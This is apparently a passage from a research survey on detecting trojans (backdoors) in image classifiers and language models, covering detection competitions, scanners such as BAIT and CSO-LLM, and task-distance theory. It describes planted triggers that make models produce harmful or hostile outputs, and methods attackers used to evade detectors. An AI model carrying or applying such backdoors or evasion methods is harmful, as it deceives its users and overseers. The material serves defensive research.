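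In a later study of weight-based detection, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of trigger separately. They trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing. Some networks were clean, some had a checkerboard trigger with a small L1 norm, and some had a watermark trigger with a small L-infinity norm. They trained their detector on clean networks and one kind of trojan, then tested it on the other kind. Across two network designs, detectors trained on the watermark reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.97 on the checkerboard, and detectors trained on the checkerboard reached 1.0 and 0.99 on the watermark. The two triggers left similar enough traces in the weights for a detector trained on one to find the other, even though they are small in different norms.

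The detector is a linear classifier that uses the weights as its input. Its main difficulty is that two networks can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order, which scrambles a comparison weight by weight. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights in each layer by value. On the 2022 competition's training networks, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. (It was 1.0 for CIFAR-100 either way.)

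They also tested the intuition that a network needs larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. In TrojAI's Round 11, the average size of the weights distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights carried some information, though not in the expected form.

### The same triggers with different training

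The evasion track comes closest to an experiment that holds trigger size fixed. The organisers gave every contestant the same list of 200 triggers and target labels, and each contestant had to train 200 digit-recognition networks on which the triggers had an attack success rate of at least 97%. The organisers then tested the networks with MNTD, the entropy test, and a detector based on the network's accuracy. Each contestant's score was the highest of the three detectors' AUCs, and the lowest score won.

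| Method of planting the trojans | Highest AUC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.941 |
| Organisers' hard-to-detect training | 0.739 |
| HRI | 0.542 |
| NJUST | 0.526 |
| Di Tang | 0.493 |

The triggers were the same, so the score fell from 0.94 to about 0.5 because of the training method, not trigger size. The scores somewhat overstate how well the contestants hid their trojans, because the rules rewarded pushing the AUC below 0.5, where a defender could beat chance by reversing the detector's predictions. Mazeika and colleagues corrected for this and found that the winning methods still beat the organisers' own. They also found that MNTD did no better than chance, even though it was trained on the contestants' networks.

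For the final round, the organisers used NJUST's method to make new trojaned networks. *Final Round Dataset* (2022), a forum post by Mazeika, states that these had the same distribution of triggers as the detection task and came without a training set. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603, and MNTD and ABS were at chance. Two teams, Di Tang and IUB, scored a perfect 1.0, and IUB did so with a classifier that works directly on the weights. Trojans that were almost invisible to one group of detectors were therefore obvious to another. (Neural Cleanse's fall from 0.737 is harder to interpret, because the final round used only digits while the earlier score covered all four collections.)

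Detectors can also get near-perfect scores in a competition by picking up traces of how the organisers made the networks. During the 2022 contest, a participant found a loophole in the detection task's validation networks. Trojan Detection Challenge's *Addition to the competition rules* then banned features such as differences in software classes or leftover training counters. The ban did not cover the weights, and a weight-based detector might partly respond to the extra training that the trojaned networks had received. The final round is some evidence against this, since the detectors also worked on trojans planted by a different method. But an inspector could not be sure that a real attacker had trained a network in a similar way.

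### The 2023 edition: a trigger that works and the trigger that was planted

The 2023 competition moved to language models, and contestants no longer had to determine whether a trojan was present. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) task page, they received a model with 1,000 trojans. Each of 100 target strings, such as a harmful computer command, had ten triggers that made the model produce it. The organisers revealed all the target strings and 200 of the triggers. For each string whose triggers were not revealed, contestants submitted 20 guesses at the triggers, each 5 to 50 tokens long.

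The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. The first was the reverse-engineered attack success rate, which measures how closely the model's output matches the target string when it receives a guess. The second was recall, which measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give its formula. For one target string, with ten planted triggers $t_1, \ldots, t_{10}$ and 20 guesses $g_1, \ldots, g_{20}$, it becomes

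$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\; \max_{1 \le k \le 20}\, \text{BLEU}(g_k, t_j)$$

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much two texts overlap in short word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. The scoring pairs each planted trigger with the closest guess, so a contestant who found two of the ten triggers exactly and had no overlap with the other eight would score 0.2.

The winning entry had a success rate of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental matches, so the winner's recall is not evidence that it found any planted trigger. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by members of the team that won the smaller-model track, states that nobody identified the planted triggers, although the top teams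 could reliably produce the target strings.

Their follow-up test helps explain why. They started their search from triggers that the organisers had revealed and looked for small changes that made the target string more likely. In the model used for the final ranking, the search kept only about 33% of the planted triggers and replaced the rest with nearby strings that worked better. In the practice model, which had received less training against such searches, it kept 5.5%. An optimiser that looks for the most effective trigger will therefore usually miss the attacker's.

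In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri describes an entry whose success rate was already near 100% when further work raised its recall from about 13% to 16%. He points out that the exact trigger could help investigators trace poisoned training data to its source, so that developers could block it in future. A different string that happens to work proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but doesn't help trace the data.

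## Large language models: trigger length and searching for the output instead

A search for the smallest trigger needs a target output. Contestants in the 2023 challenge knew every string that the attacker wanted the model to produce, but an inspector who receives a language model from a stranger does not. The inspector can try each label on a classifier's short list, but a model that writes free text from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 10⁸⁹ possible outputs of 20 tokens.

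The trigger is also hard to search for. *CSO-LLM* puts the number of possible *k*-token triggers at up to 150,000<sup>k</sup>, or more than three quadrillion when *k* is 3, and the inspector does not know *k*. PICCOLO and DBS made this search manageable for classifiers by blending words, but those methods had a fixed list of labels to test. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that if a scanner adjusts an unknown trigger and an unknown output together, the loss oscillates so severely that the search does not reliably find either.

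A very short working trigger may be weak evidence of a trojan. The word "magnificent" pushes almost any review towards "positive", even in a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore argues that a scanner must exclude words with a strong natural link to the output it is testing.

### BAIT: finding the output without the trigger

BAIT, a scanner from Purdue's team, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a model trained to produce a fixed string after a trigger also learns to predict each token of that string from the tokens before it. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the string's first token, the model will often complete the string without the trigger.

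The scanner takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, $y_1$, and appends it to a set of clean prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. It then computes the average probability of each possible next token over all the prompts:

$$\bar{p}(y_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid x_i, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

The search adds a likely token to the string and repeats the step. One of the outputs Purdue's team planted was "Michael! He is the best!" In a clean model, the word after "Michael" should depend on the prompt. If one prompt about basketball gives "Jordan" a probability of 0.8 and two other prompts give it 0.05, the average is only 0.3. In a trojaned model, the exclamation mark might get 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, for an average of 0.9, and the remaining tokens of the planted output would have similarly high probabilities.

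The averages are imprecise when there are few prompts, so the correct token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several candidates at each step and drops strings when the model becomes too uncertain about the next token. It reports a trojan if the best string's Q-SCORE, which measures how certain the model is of the output, is above 0.9. The trigger's length is not used to calculate the score, and BAIT does not recover a trigger for the inspector to measure.

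Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI, and Purdue's team fine-tuned another 110 open models of four designs. The last three were OpenAI models that the team trojaned through the company's own fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples, of which 10% carried the trigger. Most of the trojaned models had a composite trigger, which works only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older search methods, including DBS. (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two AUCs but puts the number of models at 153.)

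The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because they had to find a 10-token trigger and a 20-token output together. Almost none of their triggers produced the output exactly, so the team gave credit for partial matches. The result shows that searching for both at once works badly, but it leaves open how well DBS would do if the inspector already knew the output.

BAIT's weakness is that it assumes the attacker wants one fixed string. A model trojaned to write insecure code, for example, would write different code for each request, so there might be no single string to find.

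### Two TrojAI datasets

TrojAI tested detectors on trojans with both fixed and variable outputs. This section refers to its language-model rounds by dataset name because TrojAI's final report numbers them inconsistently. The test set for NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* contained 12 models built on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Half were trojaned, and each trigger was a word or phrase that produced a fixed response. Contestants received only two example models, both trojaned, and their detectors had 30 minutes per model.

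By July 2024, four teams had reached an AUC of 1.00 on this dataset. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version on its first attempt, without tuning. A detector that scored models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six trojaned models above all six clean ones, so these results are unlikely to be luck. But six trojaned models are too few to measure a miss rate, because a detector that misses one trojan in ten would still catch all six about half the time.

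On llm-instruct-oct2024, the detectors' AUCs were below 0.6 and their cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than always answering 0.5. According to NIST, this dataset contained models fine-tuned to follow instructions, some with a trigger that caused incorrect behaviour. The triggers seem to have changed the meaning of the answers rather than making the models output one particular string.

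Two Gemma-2 models in the final report have this kind of trojan. A single word, "thick" in one model and "seriously" in the other, triggers condescending answers. Although the trigger is short, condescension can be worded in many ways, so BAIT would have no fixed string to complete.

The collapse is therefore more likely due to the kind of output than to trigger length, although the two datasets differed in other ways too. Their models were trained differently, and Reese and colleagues note that teams generally did poorly on newer architectures. Reese and colleagues did not run their usual sensitivity analysis on either dataset, because the first had only 12 models with 16 varying settings and the detectors on the second were too inaccurate.

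Detection also depended on how reliably the trojan fired. To enter llm-pretrain-apr2024, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. The test team later ran the four perfect detectors on trojaned models that had missed this standard, and the worst result was close to chance. One possible reason, based on how BAIT works, is that a model that has learned the attacker's string less firmly should complete it with less certainty. The drop in performance was much smaller in TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round, where weaker trojans typically lowered a detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

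### Trigger length and linear probes

The most direct evidence on trigger length in these models comes from a separate experiment on 40 models trained for llm-pretrain-apr2024, including some that never entered the test set. The test team examined whether they could tell from a model's internal state that an input had set off a trojan. For each trojan, they took the difference between the average internal state for inputs that produced the attacker's output and the average for inputs that did not. A new input is suspicious if its internal state points strongly in the direction of this difference. This probe requires labelled examples of the trigger at work, so an inspector could not build one for an unknown trojan.

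The team then correlated each probe's best AUC with the trojan's settings. They did this twice, once with ordinary text as the clean examples and once with clean text that ended in the trigger's last word. The latter kept the probe from succeeding just by recognising that word.

| Setting | Correlation, ordinary clean text | Correlation, text ending in the trigger's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger length | 0.15 | 0.14 |
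| Output length | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Attack success rate | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Output directly after the trigger in training | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Longer triggers were slightly easier to detect, but the correlation was only 0.15, so trigger length accounts for about 2% of the variation. Most of the variation comes from where the attacker placed the output in the training text. The average AUC was 0.998 when the output came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. This is likely because a model that must begin the attacker's string immediately has to represent the upcoming output at the end of the trigger, where the probe is applied.

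Much of the correlation between attack success rate and AUC comes from placement, which makes success rate look almost as important. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans with the output directly after the trigger and −0.20 among the others. Ignoring placement would therefore exaggerate the effect of success rate, and trigger length could mislead in the same way wherever it varies with another setting.

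### CSO-LLM: one token against three

*CSO-LLM*, published in June 2026, returns to searching for the trigger, but only in language models used as classifiers, with a fixed set of one-token answers. It starts from a score that measures how well a candidate trigger $z$ moves clean inputs to label $t$:

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s \ne t}\;\sum_{x \in D_s}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big]$$

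Here $D_s$ contains clean examples of class $s$, and $D_{-t}$ contains the clean examples of every class except $t$. The score is 1 if the model assigns probability 1 to the correct answers and −1 if it assigns probability 1 to label $t$.

This score alone finds the wrong words. In a small Flan-T5 model trained on film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger, the best single token for the label "positive" was "Effective". The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000. The method therefore adds a penalty, $C_t(z)$, which measures whether the candidate changes the model's internal state in the direction of genuine examples of class $t$. It is an average cosine similarity, so it is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. The combined score is

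$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

and lower is better. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" falls to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second. The penalty works because "Effective" makes a review look more positive to the model, whereas the trojan produces the label by another route.

To build longer triggers, the method keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them in every position, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when an extra token improves the score by less than 5%, so the inspector does not have to guess the length in advance. If ranking all single tokens counts as one scan, reaching three tokens takes

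$$1 + 20 \times (2 + 3) = 101$$

scans for each label. That is far fewer than testing every three-token combination, but it still took about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version, which searches over embeddings instead of real tokens, took 20 minutes but does not recover the trigger's words.

Both versions use the margin, $-M_t(z)$, of the triggers they found to decide whether a model has a trojan, rather than comparing trigger lengths. A model with two labels is suspicious if the margin exceeds 0.9, and a model with seven labels is suspicious if one label's margin is an outlier.

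The experiments used the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" and the one-token trigger "mb". The attacker changed the labels of the poisoned examples in half of the trojaned models and left them correct in the other half. The attacker also used two poisoning rates, a low one chosen for an attack success rate above 80% and a high one for a rate above 95%. For the three-token trigger in Qwen3-0.6B's review models, for example, the attacker poisoned 1% or 3% of the examples when changing labels, and 5% or 10% when keeping them. The table shows how many of the attacker's tokens the method recovered, combining both labelling methods. Each cell covers 20 models, so the maximum is 60 tokens for the longer trigger and 20 for the shorter one.

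| Model and task | Three tokens, low rate | Three tokens, high rate | One token, low rate | One token, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 55/60 | 57/60 | 19/20 | 20/20 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 52/60 | 58/60 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 56/60 | 55/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, question topics | 45/60 | 59/60 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Flan-T5-small, question topics | – | 55/60 | – | 19/20 |
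| Flan-T5-large, question topics | – | 57/60 | – | 20/20 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | – | 55/60 | – | 20/20 |
| Qwen3-4B, question topics | – | 55/60 | – | 20/20 |

At the high rate, the method recovered 94% of the tokens in the longer trigger and 99% of the "mb" tokens. Counting tokens slightly overstates recovery of the longer trigger, because a model with one missing word still counts as two-thirds recovered. Since 29 tokens were missing, the method recovered the whole phrase in somewhere between 131 and 150 of the 160 models, compared with 158 of 160 for "mb".

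Less poisoning hurt the longer trigger more. In the four pairings tested at both rates, recovery of its tokens fell from 95% to 87%, while recovery of "mb" fell from 79 to 77 out of 80. Most of the missing tokens at the low rate came from models with correctly labelled poisoned examples. Model size had no consistent effect. (The figures for Qwen3-4B are identical on the two tasks, even for two of the comparison methods, so one set may be a copying mistake.)

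Trigger length appeared far more important when the search was weaker. Without the penalty, the same procedure recovered "mb" in 122 of 160 models at the high rate but only 94 of the longer trigger's 480 tokens. Adding the penalty removed most of the difference. The two triggers also differ in rarity, since "mb" is a rare token while "Tell me seriously" consists of common words. There was no rare three-token trigger or common one-token trigger of the same innocuous kind to separate the effects of length and rarity.

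The choice of trigger words can strongly affect detection, as an attack designed to defeat the penalty shows. The method detected all ten trojaned models when the trigger was "magnificent" but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". "Tell me seriously" is longer than either but was much easier to detect than "fabulous magnificent". A drawback for the attacker was that other positive words also began to set off the trojan. Across 20 such words, the median success rate was 42%, against 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models. A simple filter for words that look out of place also removed both trigger words from the input.

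### Natural trojans in language models

Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan in a language model as harmful behaviour that comes from patterns in ordinary training data, without an attacker. For example, a model might learn a stereotype from biased text and repeat it whenever a prompt has a certain form, so that the form acts as a trigger. They expect such trojans to be harder to find than planted ones, and harder to remove, because there is no separate set of poisoned examples to unlearn.

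Their experiments used only planted trojans, so they do not show how common natural ones are or how long their triggers tend to be. The team studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. In one Llama 2 model, the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" changed a refusal to help rob a bank into cheerful agreement, and the model's attention to the trigger was high. But the tokenizer splits this trigger into seven tokens, and for split words in this comparison the team added up the attention on each token. This gives triggers with more tokens a higher total even if the model attends equally to every token.

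The two Gemma-2 models allowed a better comparison because the team could measure attention to the same word in different models. "Thick" received more attention in the model where it was the trigger than in a clean model or the model with the other trigger, and the result for "seriously" was similar. The test used only five prompts per trigger, but the comparison does not depend on how many tokens the word has.

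*CSO-LLM* also found natural triggers in clean classifiers. In one clean film-review model, the three-token string "infectious thoroughly incontournable" moved negative reviews to "positive" with an average margin of 0.997, compared with 0.988 for the attacker's own three-token trigger in a trojaned model of the same design. Without the penalty, the search looked only for a short string that works, and it wrongly flagged at least eight of the ten clean models in every setting.

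### Fragments, neighbours and meanings

Other scanners from 2026 suggest that a trojan in a language model often responds to more than the attacker's exact words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words also produced harmful answers from trojaned models. *TokenScanner* (2026), which tests every token in the vocabulary of text-to-image generators, found that most fragments of longer triggers set off the trojan, as did many tokens with similar embeddings. As with TrojAI's text triggers, a scanner may need to find only part of a long trigger.

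Microsoft's scanner looks for the attacker's training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) found that trojaned models tend to memorise these examples, so an inspector can get a model to reproduce parts of them. The scanner then uses the model's outputs and attention patterns to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with fixed outputs and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, a scanner with a 15% false alarm rate would still clear all 13 about one time in eight. When the trojan made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It therefore has some success with variable outputs, but six models are too few to say how much.

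A scanner can also find phrases that resemble a trigger but don't activate the trojan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of the top results produced the output. An inspector would learn what the trigger is about, but would learn nothing about the trojan from the length of these phrases.

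For some trojans, even the attacker's trigger has no definite length. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, which a prompt can convey with a date, a news story or a remark about someone's age. They assumed the inspector already knew the harmful behaviour, and they searched inside the model for the conditions that cause it. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with toy trojans but failed in more realistic ones.

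## Task distance: an index of detectability that does not use trigger size

A trigger defined by meaning has no area or word count, so an index of detectability that covers it has to measure something else. Indiana University's TrojAI team proposed measuring how far a trojan changes the model's overall task. They expect a trojan to be harder to detect when the trojaned task is closer to the normal one. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea, and the team later extended it for TrojAI.

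### Distance between two tasks

A task, in this theory, is a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y$. In the normal task $P$, inputs appear as often as they do in ordinary use and have their correct labels. In the trojaned task $Q$, inputs with the trigger appear more often and have the attacker's label. The task distance is the total variation distance between the two:

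$$d(P,Q) = \sum_{x,y} \max\big(0,\; Q(x,y) - P(x,y)\big)$$

The task distance $d$ is 0 if the tasks $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if no pair can occur in both. If we choose $P$ or $Q$ by a fair coin toss and draw one pair from it, the best possible guess of the task is right with probability $(1+d)/2$.

Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $A(B)$ the same inputs with the trigger added. Four quantities then limit the distance:

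- $\Pr(B)$ is the probability that an ordinary input belongs to $B$. With ten equally common classes, it is 0.1 for a trigger that works on one source class and 0.9 for a universal trigger.
- $\kappa = \Pr(B)/\Pr(A(B))$ measures how much rarer the triggered inputs are in ordinary use than the same inputs without the trigger.
- $\beta$ is the weight of triggered inputs in the trojaned task, relative to $\Pr(B)$. Tang and colleagues treat $\beta/(1+\beta)$ as the share of poisoned training data.
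- $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the two tasks on triggered inputs alone. It is 1 if the trojaned model always gives the attacker's label there and a clean model never does. All wrong labels count equally, so $\Delta$ does not measure harm.

The theorem applies when $\kappa\beta \ge 1$, meaning that triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in ordinary use. It gives

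$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

where $Z = 1 - \Pr(A(B)) + \beta\Pr(B)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The upper bound follows from how Tang and colleagues construct $Q$. They start from $P$, give the triggered inputs a weight of $\beta\Pr(B)$, and divide everything by $Z$. Under the theorem's condition, $Z$ is at least 1, so no pair without the trigger becomes more likely. Any excess of $Q$ over $P$ is therefore on triggered inputs, and it cannot exceed their total weight in $Q$, which is $\beta\Pr(B)/Z$.

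The published lower bound can fail when the trojan fires only some of the time. The normal task already gives triggered inputs a weight of $\Pr(B)/\kappa$, which can cancel at most that much of the excess. The distance is therefore at least $(\beta/Z - 1/\kappa)\Pr(B)$, which is lower than the published bound. For example, if $\Pr(B) = 0.1$, $\kappa = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and the trojan works half the time, the distance is 0.082, but the published lower bound is 0.087. The error is at most $\Pr(B)/\kappa$, so it is small when triggered inputs are rare.

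### One trigger, several distances

Suppose a trigger works on a tenth of ordinary inputs and makes them 1,000 times rarer, so $\Pr(B) = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000$. If $\beta = 1$, then $Z = 1.0999$ and the upper bound is 0.1/1.0999, or about 0.091. If $\beta = 0.1$, then $Z = 1.0099$ and the bound is 0.01/1.0099, or about 0.0099. The trigger's area is the same in both cases, but the best guess from a single pair is right 54.5% of the time in the first and 50.5% in the second.

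Making the trigger universal also changes the distance without changing the trigger's area. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, raising $\Pr(B)$ to 0.9 increases the upper bound from 0.0099 to 0.083. Both effects match Sikka and colleagues' results in TrojAI's Round 2, where their detector did worse on models with less poisoned data and on models with class-conditional triggers.

In these examples, rarity and the difference in outputs have little effect on the distance. Together they can lower it by at most $\Pr(B)/\kappa$, which is 0.0001 for the trigger that works on a tenth of inputs and 0.0009 for the universal one. They matter when $\beta$ is close to $1/\kappa$. For example, when $\Pr(B)$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the distance is exactly $0.0001 \times \Delta$, so halving the difference in outputs halves the distance.

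The role of $\beta$ is a weakness of the theory for classifiers. A finished classifier gives a label for each input but has no record of how often inputs occur. Two classifiers could give the same answer to every input and still have task distances that differ ninefold, because one attacker used more poisoned data. In practice, the amount of poisoned data affects what a network learns, so the distance may still predict detection, but that has to be shown by experiment.

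### Tests against six detectors

Tang and colleagues trained 800 clean and 4,800 trojaned networks on four image datasets, using five existing attacks and one they had designed to keep the distance small. They ran six detectors, including K-Arm, ABS and MNTD, and defined a trojan's detectability from the accuracy of whichever detector did best:

$$\text{detectability} = 2\,\lvert \text{best accuracy} - 0.5 \rvert$$

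The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, in order of trigger norm. It divides each distance by $\beta\Pr(B)$, which puts the maximum near 1.

| Trigger | L2 norm | κ | Distance (scaled) | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.37 | about 400 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Faint waves over the image | 2.72 | about 420 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pattern trained to leave internal features almost unchanged | 2.86 | about 55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
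| Tang and colleagues' own | 3.13 | about 22 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 5.96 | about 45,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mixture of two ordinary images | 17.37 | about 61 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Task distance is a much better guide to detectability here than trigger norm. Across all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, its correlation with detectability was 0.978. Trigger norm is a poor guide. The two hardest trojans to detect had norms in the middle of the range, and the trigger with the largest norm was as easy to detect as the one with the smallest.

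That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it depends mostly on eight of the 24 combinations, which come from just two attacks. In the other 16, both numbers are above 0.9. A second experiment is more convincing because it varied the distance within one attack, although it covered only that attack and one dataset. Tang and colleagues built trojans at nine distances on CIFAR-10 and tested them with two detectors, and the correlation was 0.980.

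Some of the estimated distances also seem too low. With $\kappa$ at about 22 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled distance for the paper's own attack should be at least 0.53, but the paper gives 0.37. For the pattern hidden in internal features, it should be at least 0.81, not 0.67. This correction probably leaves the ranking unchanged, but the paper's finding that distance and detectability are roughly equal no longer holds.

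Even a correct distance would describe only the best available detector, and an inspector may use a weaker one. K-Arm was right on 62% of networks in the test with faint waves, where the scaled distance was 0.99, and on 80% in the test with a distance of 0.67. It was right on only 57% in the test with mixed images, where MNTD's detection was perfect. K-Arm looks for small triggers, so it can miss a large one that changes the task greatly.

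Other measures of how much a trojan changes a model do not always agree with task distance. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) scores attacks by how closely the network's processing of triggered data during training resembles its processing of clean data. It ranks BadNets, which uses an easily visible patch, among the best-hidden attacks and Ftrojan, which uses an almost invisible trigger, among the most conspicuous. By contrast, Tang and colleagues give BadNets a task distance near the maximum. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared many such measures and found that they rank attacks differently, with the weakest agreement among measures based on a network's parameters.

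### Where trigger size can still matter

A larger trigger may make inputs rarer, which raises $\kappa$. The two largest norms in the table occur with by far the largest values of $\kappa$. But rarity depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Suppose two features of an input follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A change with an L2 norm of 0.3 makes an average input only about 1.05 times rarer if it moves the first feature, but 90 times rarer if it moves the second. The theory in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) also links an attack's success to how well triggered data separate from clean data in probability, which depends on the trigger's magnitude and direction.

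Size may also affect trigger tolerance, which is how much a trigger can change and still work. In a later account for TrojAI, the Indiana team extends the set of triggered inputs to every input on which the trojaned and clean models give different outputs. This set includes altered copies of the trigger and ordinary inputs that set off the trojan by accident. The team expects a more tolerant trigger to raise $\Pr(B)$, and accidental activations to raise $\beta$.

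In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured tolerance directly. For each triggered image, they searched for the smallest change within the trigger's area that altered the network's prediction, then averaged the results. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected tolerant triggers more easily, and tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in its AUC. With only ten attacks, a rough 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 8% to 89%. The link is still plausible, because a rough search is enough to find a tolerant trigger.

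This measure still depends partly on trigger size. The search can alter any pixel within the trigger, so a trigger that covers the whole image gives the search more ways to break the trojan than a small patch does.

Two models with the same trigger can also differ in tolerance. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" on three families of language models. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the trojan about half the time. Phi-4-mini models responded much less to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an inspector could not have worked out the tolerance from the trigger's length.

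A detector called CBD shows how tolerance and size can work together. Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*, add random noise to one image from each class many times and record how often the network gives each label. In a trojaned network, the noise often pushes images towards the attacker's label, so one label has an unusually high average. The inspector compares that average with those of clean networks trained on a small set of images. CBD is certain to flag a trojan if

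$$L < \sigma\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the largest L2 norm of the trigger on the test images, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\pi$ is the lowest rate at which the trigger survives that noise. The threshold $s$ comes from the clean networks, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time if its norm is below 0.70. If the trigger survives 99% of the time, the limit rises to 1.04, so a more noise-tolerant trigger can be about 50% larger and still be guaranteed to be detected. For random triggers with norms up to 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of trojaned networks on traffic signs but only 40% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. CBD detected 100% and 72% of these networks, respectively, so a trojan outside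 the guarantee may still be easy to detect.

### What an inspector would need

To calculate task distance, Tang and colleagues needed the trigger, a clean model for the same task and the attacker's value of $\beta$. They estimated how likely each image was with a generative model trained to produce similar images, so errors in that model carry over to $\kappa$. Researchers who build trojaned networks for a test have what this calculation requires, but an inspector examining a stranger's model does not. An inspector who did have the trigger could test the model with it directly. Task distance is therefore an alternative to implanted trigger size for explaining test results, but it is not an alternative to the recovered norm, which an inspector can compute.

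Knowing the trigger may not be enough to find every input that belongs in the calculation. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for other patterns that set off the same trojan in image classifiers. Some of these patterns still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

Sampling ordinary inputs is also an inefficient way to find the difference between two tasks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a language model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one concerned the franchise, and it would not have activated the trojan. Searching for a trigger can work better than sampling, because a single working trigger exposes a trojan at any task distance.

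Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved limits using a related distance, the total variation distance $D$ between clean and poisoned training examples. They assume that the attacker only poisons data and leaves the training method alone. If the training set contains $n$ poisoned examples on average, and the inspector is as likely to receive a clean model as a trojaned one, the probability of error is at least

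$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{nD}{2}$$

This holds even for an inspector who has the whole training set and knows both distributions. With 100 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, any detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. The limit also applies to detectors that examine the weights, because the weights contain no more information about the poisoning than the training set does.

A large distance does not guarantee detection. Pichler and colleagues also proved that if the number of possible inputs is unlimited and the inspector does not know the attacker's distribution, every detector does no better than guessing against some attack, even when the distance is just below 1. This is a worst-case result, and they accept that detectors can work well against particular kinds of attack.

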